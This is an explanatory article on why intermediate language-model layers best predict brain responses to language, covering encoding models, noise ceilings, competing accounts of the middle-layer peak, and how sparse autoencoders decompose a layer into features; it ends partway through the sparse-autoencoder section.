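# Do sparse autoencoder features explain why intermediate language-model layers predict brain responses to language?

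## How language-model layers are used to predict brain responses

Neuroscientists use language models to predict how a person's brain will respond to a story or a sentence. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words, usually the next word from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that every layer updates. This vector, called the residual stream, carries the model's information about the token and its context. Researchers can take the vectors for a whole story from any layer and use regression to predict brain activity from them.

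In most studies, predictions of brain responses improve from the early layers to the intermediate ones and then get worse towards the last, a pattern called the middle-layer peak. Researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to meaning, which they think the middle layers represent most fully. Others attribute it to next-word prediction or to general statistical properties of the layers, and a few doubt that depth matters much. Since 2025, some researchers have used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as thousands of separate features, many of them simple enough for a person to label. Researchers can use these features to investigate which kinds of content the predictions depend on.

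### What the recordings measure

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that active neurons cause. Each scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number for each. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used voxels 2.6 millimetres on a side and one scan every two seconds. The blood response peaks several seconds after the neural activity and takes several more to fade. Speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so a two-second scan covers six to eight tokens and is also affected by earlier ones. fMRI can therefore locate a response to within a few millimetres but cannot isolate the response to one word of continuous speech.

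Two faster methods fill part of that gap. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field outside the skull up to a thousand times a second, but locates the source only to within centimetres. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain, in patients who have them for medical reasons. It is precise in time and place, but covers only the patches of cortex where surgeons put electrodes. Researchers have used ECoG to compare the order of a model's layers with the timing of brain responses.

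Many studies restrict the analysis to the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language. Its position differs from person to person, so researchers locate it in each participant. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Each participant reads sentences and lists of nonwords such as "blork". Within 12 broad frontal and temporal zones, the researchers keep the 10% of voxels that respond most strongly to the sentences relative to the nonwords. Other groups score the whole cortex, which lowers the average score because most of the cortex has little to do with language.

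### From a story to a predicted scan

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a brain response from features of the language a person hears or reads. Antonello and colleagues used a procedure typical of studies that use stories. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a brain scanner. The researchers ran the transcripts through a language model and saved one layer's vector for every word. In the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model family, that vector has 7,168 entries.

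Words and scans arrive at different rates, so the next step is to resample the word vectors to one vector per scan. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of doing this in *LITcoder* and found that keeping only the last token in each scan gave consistently lower scores than methods that used all the tokens. The blood response is slow, so Antonello and colleagues gave the regression four copies of the features, from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, to estimate how strongly each voxel reflects each delay. For OPT's 30-billion-parameter model, this makes 28,672 predictors, fitted to roughly 33,000 scans.

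With so many predictors, ordinary least squares would fit the noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. If $y$ is one voxel's response over all training scans, $X$ the matrix of features (a row per scan, a column per feature) and $\beta$ the weights, ridge regression chooses

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

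The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers choose it by testing several values on part of the training data. They repeat the fit for every voxel and every layer.

In a made-up example with two features and one voxel, a regression fitted to scans 1 to 4 predicts the voxel's responses in scans 5 to 8.

| Scan | Feature A | Feature B | Measured response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
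| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

In the training scans, $X^\top X$ has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $X^\top y$ is (8, 6). Least squares would give weights of 8/4 = 2 and 6/4 = 1.5. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 4$ gives 8/8 = 1 and 6/8 = 0.75. The ridge weights produce the predictions in the last column, which correlate with the measured responses at r = 0.52. The penalty halves both weights here, so the correlation is the same as it would be with least squares. Real features overlap heavily, and the penalty then has the strongest effect on combinations of features that vary least in the training data, because the estimated weights for those combinations are mostly noise.

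The regression is deliberately simple. *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI* (Jain and Huth, 2018) explains that fMRI data are too few and too noisy to fit a flexible nonlinear model, so the language model does all the nonlinear processing and the regression only takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A layer could therefore contain the relevant information and still score badly if a weighted sum can't extract it.

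The choice of test data matters as much as the regression. Neighbouring scans resemble each other because both the blood response and the story change slowly. Binhuraib and colleagues found that assigning scans to training and test sets at random gave substantially higher scores than using unbroken blocks of time. Random assignment can raise a model's score because test scans resemble neighbouring training scans, even if the model contains no information about language.

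### Brain scores and noise ceilings

The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on data not used for fitting. Researchers usually compute it for each voxel and then average across voxels. Its size depends heavily on the recordings. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) reported an average fMRI score of 0.048 over the brain, using single presentations of isolated sentences. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience* (2024) used 20 hours of data per person and reported scores above 0.7 in many individual voxels. The difference between these scores has little to do with which language model is better.

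The noise ceiling puts scores in proportion. It is the highest score that any model could reach, given how unreliable the measurement is. Suppose that a voxel's response consists of a signal with variance $\sigma_s^2$, the same each time a person hears the story, plus noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, fresh each time. If researchers average $n$ repetitions, a model that captures the signal perfectly will score

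$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 / n}} .$$

If the noise variance in a brain recording is four times the signal variance, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is 0.45 for one hearing of a story and 0.85 for the average of ten. This is why Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times.

Many studies divide the brain score by the ceiling. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best models predict "nearly 100%" of the explainable variance in two of its three datasets. In the more reliable of those two, the estimated ceiling was a correlation of only 0.32, so a model that reaches it accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the recordings.

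Estimated ceilings also tend to be too low, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the common estimators and found a downward bias whenever the repetitions come from different people, because each brain expresses the shared signal differently. They checked the formulas on simulations and on recordings of people looking at pictures or watching television. They did not test language data, but Caucheteux and King's results are consistent with this bias. Caucheteux and King estimated a ceiling of 0.020 for MEG by predicting each person's responses from everyone else's, yet a language model scored 0.041, even though no model can exceed the true ceiling. Maier and colleagues advise reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling.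 For Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, with an estimated ceiling of 0.060, the range would be 0.048 to about 0.80.

An error in the noise ceiling cannot change which layer best predicts a given voxel, because every layer's score for that voxel is divided by the same number. The finding that middle layers predict best is therefore less sensitive to such errors than any claim about how much of the brain's response a model explains.

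A comparison between two scores depends on whether it uses the correlation, r, or its square, r², which is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a correlation of 0.304 for all the features of one layer and 0.285 for a subset of them. The subset reaches 94% of the full score in r but 88% in r². Noise ceilings can cause a similar confusion. A common method estimates the reliability of the responses by correlating their averages from two halves of the repetitions and correcting for the smaller amount of data in each half. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reliability is the upper limit on explained variance, not on the correlation, and that most of the literature it surveys misreads it. If the reliability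 is 0.36, the highest possible correlation is 0.6. A model with a correlation of 0.3 then reaches half the ceiling in r and explains a quarter of the explainable variance. Mistakenly dividing 0.3 by 0.36 would give 83%.

A score for a subset of features leaves open whether other features could have done the same job. Variance partitioning addresses this. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* lists it among the methods for describing what each set of features contributes to a joint prediction. The researcher fits three encoding models, one on set A, one on set B and one on both together, and subtracts:

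- unique to A = r²(A and B) − r²(B)
- unique to B = r²(A and B) − r²(A)
- shared = r²(A) + r²(B) − r²(A and B)

If feature set A alone explains 8% of the variance in brain responses, feature set B alone 6% and the two together 10%, then A uniquely explains 4%, B uniquely explains 2%, and 4% is shared. The regression can't attribute the shared part to either A or B. This matters a great deal for language because a word's meaning, grammar, frequency and predictability are correlated. A feature set can predict brain responses almost as well as a whole layer and still uniquely explain little of the variance.

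### The middle-layer peak

Jain and Huth's 2018 study was one of the first to find that some layers of a language model predict brain responses better than others. They used a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that takes in words one at a time and carries a running state forward. Six people listened to 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a little over two hours of speech. Jain and Huth fitted a separate encoding model for each combination of layer and context length, from 0 to 19 preceding words, then tested all 60 on a ten-minute story. Layer 2 with long context predicted best. Without context, it did about as well as a static embedding, a word vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. Adding a single preceding word improved its predictions sharply, and the gains levelled off after 10 to 15 words. Replacing the true context with random words made the predictions worse,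 as did using the context from another occurrence of the same word, so layer 2's advantage depended on what the speaker had actually just said. A model with three layers can't show much about how prediction changes with depth.

Toneva and Wehbe (2019) compared deeper models in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a scanner, one word every half second. Toneva and Wehbe scored each layer by how often they could use its predictions to tell which of two 40-second stretches of text a person had been reading. When the models received more than 15 words of context, the middle layers scored best. The deepest layers improved quickly over the first ten words of context and then declined. The clearest evidence came from two transformers, 12-layer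 BERT and 19-layer Transformer-XL, because the third layered model in the study had only two layers, too few to have a clear middle.

Schrimpf and colleagues widened the comparison to 43 models and three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, fMRI from people listening to five-minute stories, and ECoG from people reading sentences word by word. Within the language network, intermediate layers predicted responses significantly better than the first layer or the output layer. For GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model and the best performer overall, middle-to-late layers did best on both fMRI datasets, while earlier layers did better on the ECoG data. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the ECoG electrodes recorded responses to individual words, while the passage data recorded responses to whole sentences.

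The models in that comparison differed in size, training text and design. Caucheteux and King removed much of this variation by training 36 small transformers, of 4 to 12 layers, on the same Wikipedia text. They compared the models with fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people who read isolated Dutch sentences of 9 to 15 words. In every architecture, scores followed an inverted U across the layers. The middle layers, defined as those from half to three-quarters of the way through the network, scored higher than the input layer by 0.031 in fMRI and 0.009 in MEG. They scored higher than the output layer by 0.011 and 0.003, so the rise to the peak was nearly three times as large as the drop after it. These margins are small in absolute terms, but a typical middle layer's fMRI score was only 0.048.

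These four groups used four different measures: summed r², accuracy at telling passages apart, correlation relative to a ceiling, and raw correlation. The heights of their peaks are therefore not comparable, but their agreement on the shape is less likely to be an artifact of one scoring method. Newer models show the same shape. Guo, Wu and Yiu found a peak of r = 0.310 at layers 20 to 24 of GPT-2 XL, with scores below 0.20 at layers 4 and 44, so the scores fell as steeply as they rose. A model from Meta's open Llama family peaked at layers 12 to 16 with r = 0.341. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) also found that the middle layers were typically the most predictive. There are doubts about what the peak means, partly because *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*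 (2026) found that all 12 layers of a multilingual model gave much the same map of the cortex.

Language models differ more in where their best layer lies than in whether they have one. Antonello and colleagues found that OPT models predicted fMRI responses best about three-quarters of the way through their layers, whereas first-generation LLaMA models peaked relatively early and then declined slowly. The listeners, stories and regression were identical, so the difference must come from the language models. Antonello and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's much larger training set (1.4 trillion tokens against 180 billion) improved its scores, but they do not explain the different layer pattern.

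The recording method may shift the peak as well. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted MEG responses to the same *Harry Potter* book, and the best layer was layer 7 for GPT-2 XL and layer 3 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They call both layers intermediate, but only in the sense that they are neither first nor last. Layer 7 of 48 is about 15% of the way through GPT-2 XL, while the fMRI peak for the same model is near the halfway point. Zhou and colleagues chose the layer by its average score over all words and all time windows around each word's appearance, including the first tenth of a second, when the best-predicted responses came from visual areas at the back of the head. Such an average may well favour layers that stay close to the individual word, in line with Schrimpf and colleagues' reading of their ECoG result. But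 MEG does not always produce an early peak, since Caucheteux and King found the usual inverted U in their MEG data.

An explanation of the peak must account for both the rise in prediction accuracy from early to middle layers and the decline from middle to late layers. The rise is easier to explain, because early layers have combined little context and brain responses to language depend on context. The decline is harder to explain, because late layers get all their information about the text from the middle layers. Some information useful for the prediction must either be lost in the later layers or change into a form that a weighted sum can no longer extract.

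## Prediction, feature discovery and dimensionality as explanations

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models and found that those that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores. Caucheteux and King found a similar correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues took their result as evidence that next-word prediction is a fundamental part of how people process language. This idea draws on predictive coding, a theory first developed for vision. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives and uses the error to revise its expectations. Electrical recordings had already shown distinctive brain responses to words that do not fit their context, and supporters of the theory interpret these as error signals.

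This explanation does not easily account for the middle-layer peak. From first to last, a language model's layers generally become more useful for predicting the next word. If a layer matched the brain because it predicted the next word, the last layers should have the highest brain scores.

### Predictions that reach further ahead

Perhaps the brain predicts something other than the next word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested whether listeners anticipate language several words ahead and at a more abstract level. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people, who had each listened to 26 minutes of spoken stories on average. Their baseline was an encoding model fitted to layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2. To this they added a "forecast window", which consisted of the layer's vectors for seven consecutive later words. The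 forecast score is the resulting gain in brain score:

$$F^{(d)} = R\big(X \oplus \tilde{X}^{(d)}\big) - R(X)$$

Here $X$ is the layer's vector for the current word, $\tilde{X}^{(d)}$ is the window whose last word is $d$ words ahead, $\oplus$ joins the two sets of predictors, and $R$ is the brain score.

The gain was largest at $d = 8$, when the window ran from two to eight words ahead and ended about three seconds after the current word. This gain was 23% of the average brain score, and replacing the window with random vectors produced no gain. The best distance was slightly longer in frontal than in temporal areas, with a difference of 0.9 words between the inferior frontal gyrus and one part of the temporal lobe.

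Caucheteux and colleagues also separated syntax from meaning. For each word, they generated ten continuations with the same syntax as the true one but different meanings. They averaged GPT-2's vectors over the ten to keep what the continuations shared, mainly their syntax, then subtracted this average from the true continuation's vector to get the semantic part. Semantic windows improved predictions of brain responses most at eight words ahead, and syntactic windows at five.

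These gains are weaker evidence of prediction than they first appear, because GPT-2's vector for a later word depends on all the words before it, so the window also adds information about the current word and its context. When the researchers replaced the true later words with words that GPT-2 generated, the gain was smaller but similar. The generated words contain no information about the rest of the story beyond what GPT-2 could infer from the words so far. If listeners form similar expectations, these words should produce a gain, but they could also do so by expressing the existing context in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily.

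Caucheteux and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further, adding the objective of predicting its original layer 8 activations eight words ahead. Compared with further training on next-word prediction alone, this raised brain scores by just over 2% in frontal and parietal language areas and had no significant effect in auditory areas. If the brain does predict meaning several words ahead, a middle layer could match it better than a last layer that concentrates on a single word. But the study does not explain why layer 8 has the advantage, because the researchers chose that layer for its high brain scores in earlier work.

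### Feature discovery

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept that representations which predict words well also predict brain responses well, but attribute both to a common cause. To predict the next word, a network has to pick up parts of speech, the topic, which person a pronoun refers to and many other regularities. This information is useful for many purposes, including predicting brain responses. In this argument, a "feature" is any such linguistic information, whatever form it takes in the network, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

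Antonello and Huth compared 97 representations of the same stories, taken from static embeddings, the layers of GPT-2, BERT and other language models, systems that label grammar or names, and translation models. Five people had each listened to about five hours of podcasts in a scanner. For each representation, Antonello and Huth computed the average brain score over language-responsive voxels and measured how well a linear regression could predict the next word from it. The two measures correlated at 0.847, which replicated the earlier finding.

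They then measured how much each representation has in common with the others. A small linear network compressed static embeddings of the text into 20 numbers, keeping whatever was most useful for reconstructing one representation. Other linear networks then used those 20 numbers to reconstruct each of the other representations. A representation had a high generality score if its 20 numbers usually gave smaller errors than those from other representations. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864, slightly but not significantly higher than the correlation for next-word prediction.

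In a third comparison, Antonello and Huth measured how well each representation transferred to the middle of an English-to-German translation network. This measure also correlated strongly with brain scores, at 0.780. Treating the correlation as causal would imply that the brain processes English by translating it into German, even though none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

The German example shows that correlations of this size cannot identify the brain's objective. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that such correlations also cannot establish generality as the cause. Their comparison of layers is more informative, because a model's last layers predict words best but are not the most general. In two sizes of GPT-2, next-word prediction improved almost steadily with depth, whereas brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through and then fell sharply.

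An average over the cortex could still hide a few regions that track next-word predictions, so Antonello and Huth used variance partitioning to compare layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which had the highest brain score, with layer 12, the last layer. Layer 9 explained some variance that layer 12 did not, but layer 12 explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex. Adding layer 12 to the regression made the predictions slightly worse, because its predictors overlapped heavily with those of layer 9 and added little information.

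Layer 12 gets its information about the text from layer 9, so it could only have improved the regression by making some of that information easier to extract with a weighted sum. The result means that the final layers make the next word easier to extract in this way without detectably improving predictions of fMRI responses.

Supporters of predictive coding could reply that the brain may have learned language through prediction without representing each next word as it listens, that its predictions may concern concepts instead of words, or that fMRI may be too slow to record them. Antonello and Huth find conceptual prediction plausible but currently too vague to test, and they ask its supporters for a version that experiments could refute. They claim that encoding models give no particular support to predictive coding in the brain, which seems right given the layer evidence, but they do not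 regard their results as evidence against it.

### Abstraction followed by prediction

The feature-discovery argument does little to explain why the useful information should be most accessible in the middle layers. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose that a language model first combines the words into an increasingly rich and abstract representation of the text, then turns this representation into a probability for each possible next token. Brain scores rise during the first phase and fall during the second, as the model narrows its representation to what matters for the next token.

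To find the boundary between the phases, Cheng and Antonello used intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions a layer's representations use. A vector with 4,096 entries could vary in 4,096 independent ways, but the vectors for real text lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers can specify any point on it.

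The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the more dimensions there are, the more similar a point's distances to its nearest neighbours become. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are evenly spread at that scale, the ratio has the density

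$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1,$$

and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is typically only 3.5% further.

The nearest neighbours may mostly reflect noise, while the curvature of the surface distorts comparisons between distant ones. Cheng and Antonello therefore used a more general estimator, which compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th neighbours and reduces to the formula above when $k = 1$. They tried a range of values of $k$ and chose one at which the estimate was stable, which was $k = 32$ for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. Their points were the last-token vectors of 10,000 random 20-word passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. The estimate does not depend on the stories that people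 heard in the scanner, so it describes how a layer represents language in general.

The idea that dimensionality is a sign of abstraction comes from work on language models alone. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured five 32-layer models and found that dimensionality rose to a peak and then fell in all of them. The peak was much lower when they shuffled the words of the text, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak depends on learned structure in language. It ran roughly from layer 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, including Llama-3, but from layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT. Antonello and colleagues likewise found that brain scores peak later in OPT than in first-generation LLaMA.

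Cheng, Doimo and colleagues also trained small classifiers to extract information from each layer. Through the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering sentence length, but reached or approached their best accuracy at detecting two swapped words, a noun that did not belong and clauses in the wrong order. This supports the proposed first phase. It gives less support to the second, because accuracy on these grammatical and semantic tasks then stayed roughly constant through the later layers. The classifiers for these tasks were nonlinear, so they might have recovered information that a weighted sum no longer could. But linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also kept their accuracy after the peak. A loss of the information needed for these tasks therefore does not explain why brain scores fall in the late layers.

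High dimensionality is not a measure of meaning in particular, either. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. With "that", each clause sits inside the one before it. These nested sentences had higher dimensionality in six language models, and in most of the models the difference emerged around the general peak. By contrast, a relative clause in the middle of a sentence raised dimensionality mostly before the peak, and an ambiguous relative clause raised it slightly throughout. The peak therefore coincides with the processing of nested grammar at least as clearly as with that of meaning.

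### How closely dimensionality follows brain scores

Cheng and Antonello compared dimensionality with brain scores for three podcast listeners, using the same procedure as Antonello and colleagues. Across the layers of four models, the average correlation between the two was between 0.85 and 0.96. They also estimated surprisal at each layer, using a learned linear map from that layer to the model's output. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, brain scores peaked at layer 17, where surprisal began to fall steeply. The change was more gradual in Pythia, another family of open models.

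Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models and ECoG recordings from nine patients. For the language models they found the following peaks, and the following rank correlations with fMRI scores across layers:

| Model | Layers | Peak dimensionality | Best layer, fMRI | Best layer, ECoG | Correlation, dimensionality | Correlation, surprisal |
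|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 (not significant) | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91 | −0.39 (not significant) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94 | −0.27 (not significant) |

Across layers, the correlation between surprisal and brain scores is fairly strong in OPT, where both improve over the first two-thirds of the layers, and weak in Pythia, where brain scores start to decline much earlier. If next-word prediction explained the layer curve, these correlations would be close to −1. Dimensionality follows the brain scores in both families, although their peaks lie at different relative depths. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello entered surprisal and dimensionality into one statistical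 model of the fMRI scores, a one-standard-deviation increase in dimensionality went with a 0.63 increase in brain score, and surprisal had no remaining effect.

Dimensionality and brain scores also develop together during training. In early training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, neither curve had its final shape. Both grew as training continued, and both peaks settled around layer 13. A fixed property of the architecture, such as a layer's position, could not produce this pattern.

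The high correlations need caution because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 12 to 40 layers provide far fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. Any two smooth curves with nearby peaks will also correlate strongly. The choice of measure matters too. The participation ratio, a linear measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions, worked well for OPT but had a correlation of −0.05 with brain scores in Pythia-6.9B. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* reports that neither dimensionality nor surprisal followed the layer curve in a multilingual model. The peaks also do not always coincide exactly. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that two models' representations of captions predicted visual brain responses best just after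 the last high-dimensional phase.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that dimensionality causes high brain scores. To test this, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello assigned each word a random vector and transformed it into feature spaces of increasing dimensionality. Brain scores rose a little and then levelled off at about 0.04, even when the dimensionality exceeded 150. The best layers of the language and speech models had lower dimensionality and scores above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimensionality is a by-product of learning rich features, some of which are useful for predicting the brain.

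Their training experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained one layer of WavLM, a speech model, to predict fMRI responses, the layer's brain scores, dimensionality and semantic content all rose. They measured semantic content by how well a regression could recover the static embedding of the current word. When they instead trained that layer to match the representations of Llama-3-8B, brain scores and semantic content rose but dimensionality did not. A layer can therefore predict brain responses better without using more dimensions. Semantic content rose in both experiments, although a static embedding captures only part of what a passage means.

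### What the accounts imply for the layers

The explanations lead to different expectations about brain scores at each depth:

| Explanation | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain predicts the next word | Low, with little information about the next word | Higher | Highest |
| The brain predicts meaning several words ahead | Low, except perhaps in auditory areas | High, if these layers best represent upcoming meaning | Lower, if these layers concentrate on one word |
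| Word prediction leads models to discover general features | Low, because the layers stay close to the input words | Highest, with the widest range of useful information | Lower, because the layers specialise in the next word |
| Abstraction comes before prediction | Rising with dimensionality | Highest near the dimensionality peak | Falling as dimensionality falls |

The middle-layer peak contradicts only the next-word account. Longer-range prediction is compatible with a middle-layer peak, but does not require one unless its supporters can show independently that upcoming meaning is most accessible in those layers. Feature discovery and the two-phase account predict the same curve shape, and Antonello helped develop both. Their predictions would differ for a layer with high dimensionality but little generally useful information. The random features are an extreme case of this, and their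 low scores suggest that usefulness matters more than the number of dimensions.

Surprisal, generality and dimensionality each reduce a layer to a single number, so none of them identifies the information that makes the middle layers predictive. For example, a layer might use 30 dimensions where an earlier one used 20, and have twice the brain score. The additional dimensions might represent who did what to whom, the mood of the story or the nesting of clauses, and the brain score might depend on only one of these. Many kinds of information become more accessible over the same early layers, so comparisons between layers cannot easily separate them. Variance partitioning between whole layers shows that layer 9 of GPT-2 contains useful information that layer 12 does not make available, but it does not identify that information either.

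Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello acknowledge that intrinsic dimensionality measures the number of degrees of freedom but not what they represent. To find out which content matters, researchers have to divide a single layer's activity by content and compare how well the parts predict the same voxels, while controlling for each part's dimensionality.

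## How sparse autoencoders break a layer into features

The simplest way to divide a layer's activity, taking each number in the token's vector separately, works poorly because single units in a network rarely have a single meaning. The clearest evidence comes from neurons, the individual units inside a layer. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, less than 2%. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic and describe them as a key barrier to interpreting language models.

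The usual explanation is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the layer, and a token's vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of an elephant and a pink ball, whose joint representation is close to the sum of their separate representations. A layer with 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.025, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. If only a few features are present at a time, these small overlaps cause little confusion.

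Coordinates can also have mixed meanings without superposition. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and two features, each at 45 degrees to both coordinate axes. Both coordinates respond to both features, but rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions.

### Why the weights of an encoding model are ambiguous

Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that superposition makes the regression weights of encoding models non-identifiable because different combinations of meanings can produce identical predictions, so the weights do not show which meanings a voxel responds to.

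In a made-up example, a layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are (1, 0) for time, (0, 1) for place, and (−0.6, −0.8) for number. A person hears three words, each with a different feature active at strength 1. Voxel A responds to the time and place words but not to the number word. Voxel B responds only to the number word, with a drop below baseline.

| Word | Layer vector | Voxel A | Voxel B | Prediction for both |
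|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Place | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Number | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The regression weights depend on a voxel's responses only through $X^\top y$, which is (0.6, 0.8) for both voxels. Least squares without a constant term therefore gives both voxels the weights (0.3, 0.4), and ridge regression would also give them identical weights, whatever the penalty. A constant term would separate these two voxels because it acts as a third predictor, but the ambiguity would return with a fourth feature. Using the strengths of the three features as predictors instead would give the correct weights, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for voxel A and (0, 0, −1) for voxel B.

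The example exaggerates the effect on prediction. In a real layer the directions overlap much less, so if a voxel responds to one feature, a regression on the layer's coordinates might predict the voxel quite well. Interpreting the regression's weights is harder. If a layer has 1,600 dimensions and 16,000 features, 1,600 weights cannot determine a voxel's sensitivity to each feature.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

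To use feature strengths as predictors, researchers first have to find the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from the layer's activity alone, without labels. It has an encoder, which turns the layer's vector into a longer list of feature activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from that list. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used the standard form:

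$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $f(x)$ the list of activations and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants that the SAE learns along with the two matrices. Training minimises

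$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. It favours reconstructions that use few features. Without it, an SAE with more features than the layer has dimensions could copy its input and leave the meanings as mixed as before.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example above. Its encoder and decoder use the same directions, $b_d$ is zero, and $b_e$ is −0.5 for every feature. The token "yesterday" has the vector (2, 0.5).

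| Feature | Encoder's result before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Place | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Number | −1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −2.1 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the time direction by 1.5 and returns (1.5, 0). The error is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the penalty adds 0.3 and the loss is 0.8. The SAE represents the word with a single active feature, but its output omits the word's small place component and understates its time component. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to lower the average loss over many tokens.

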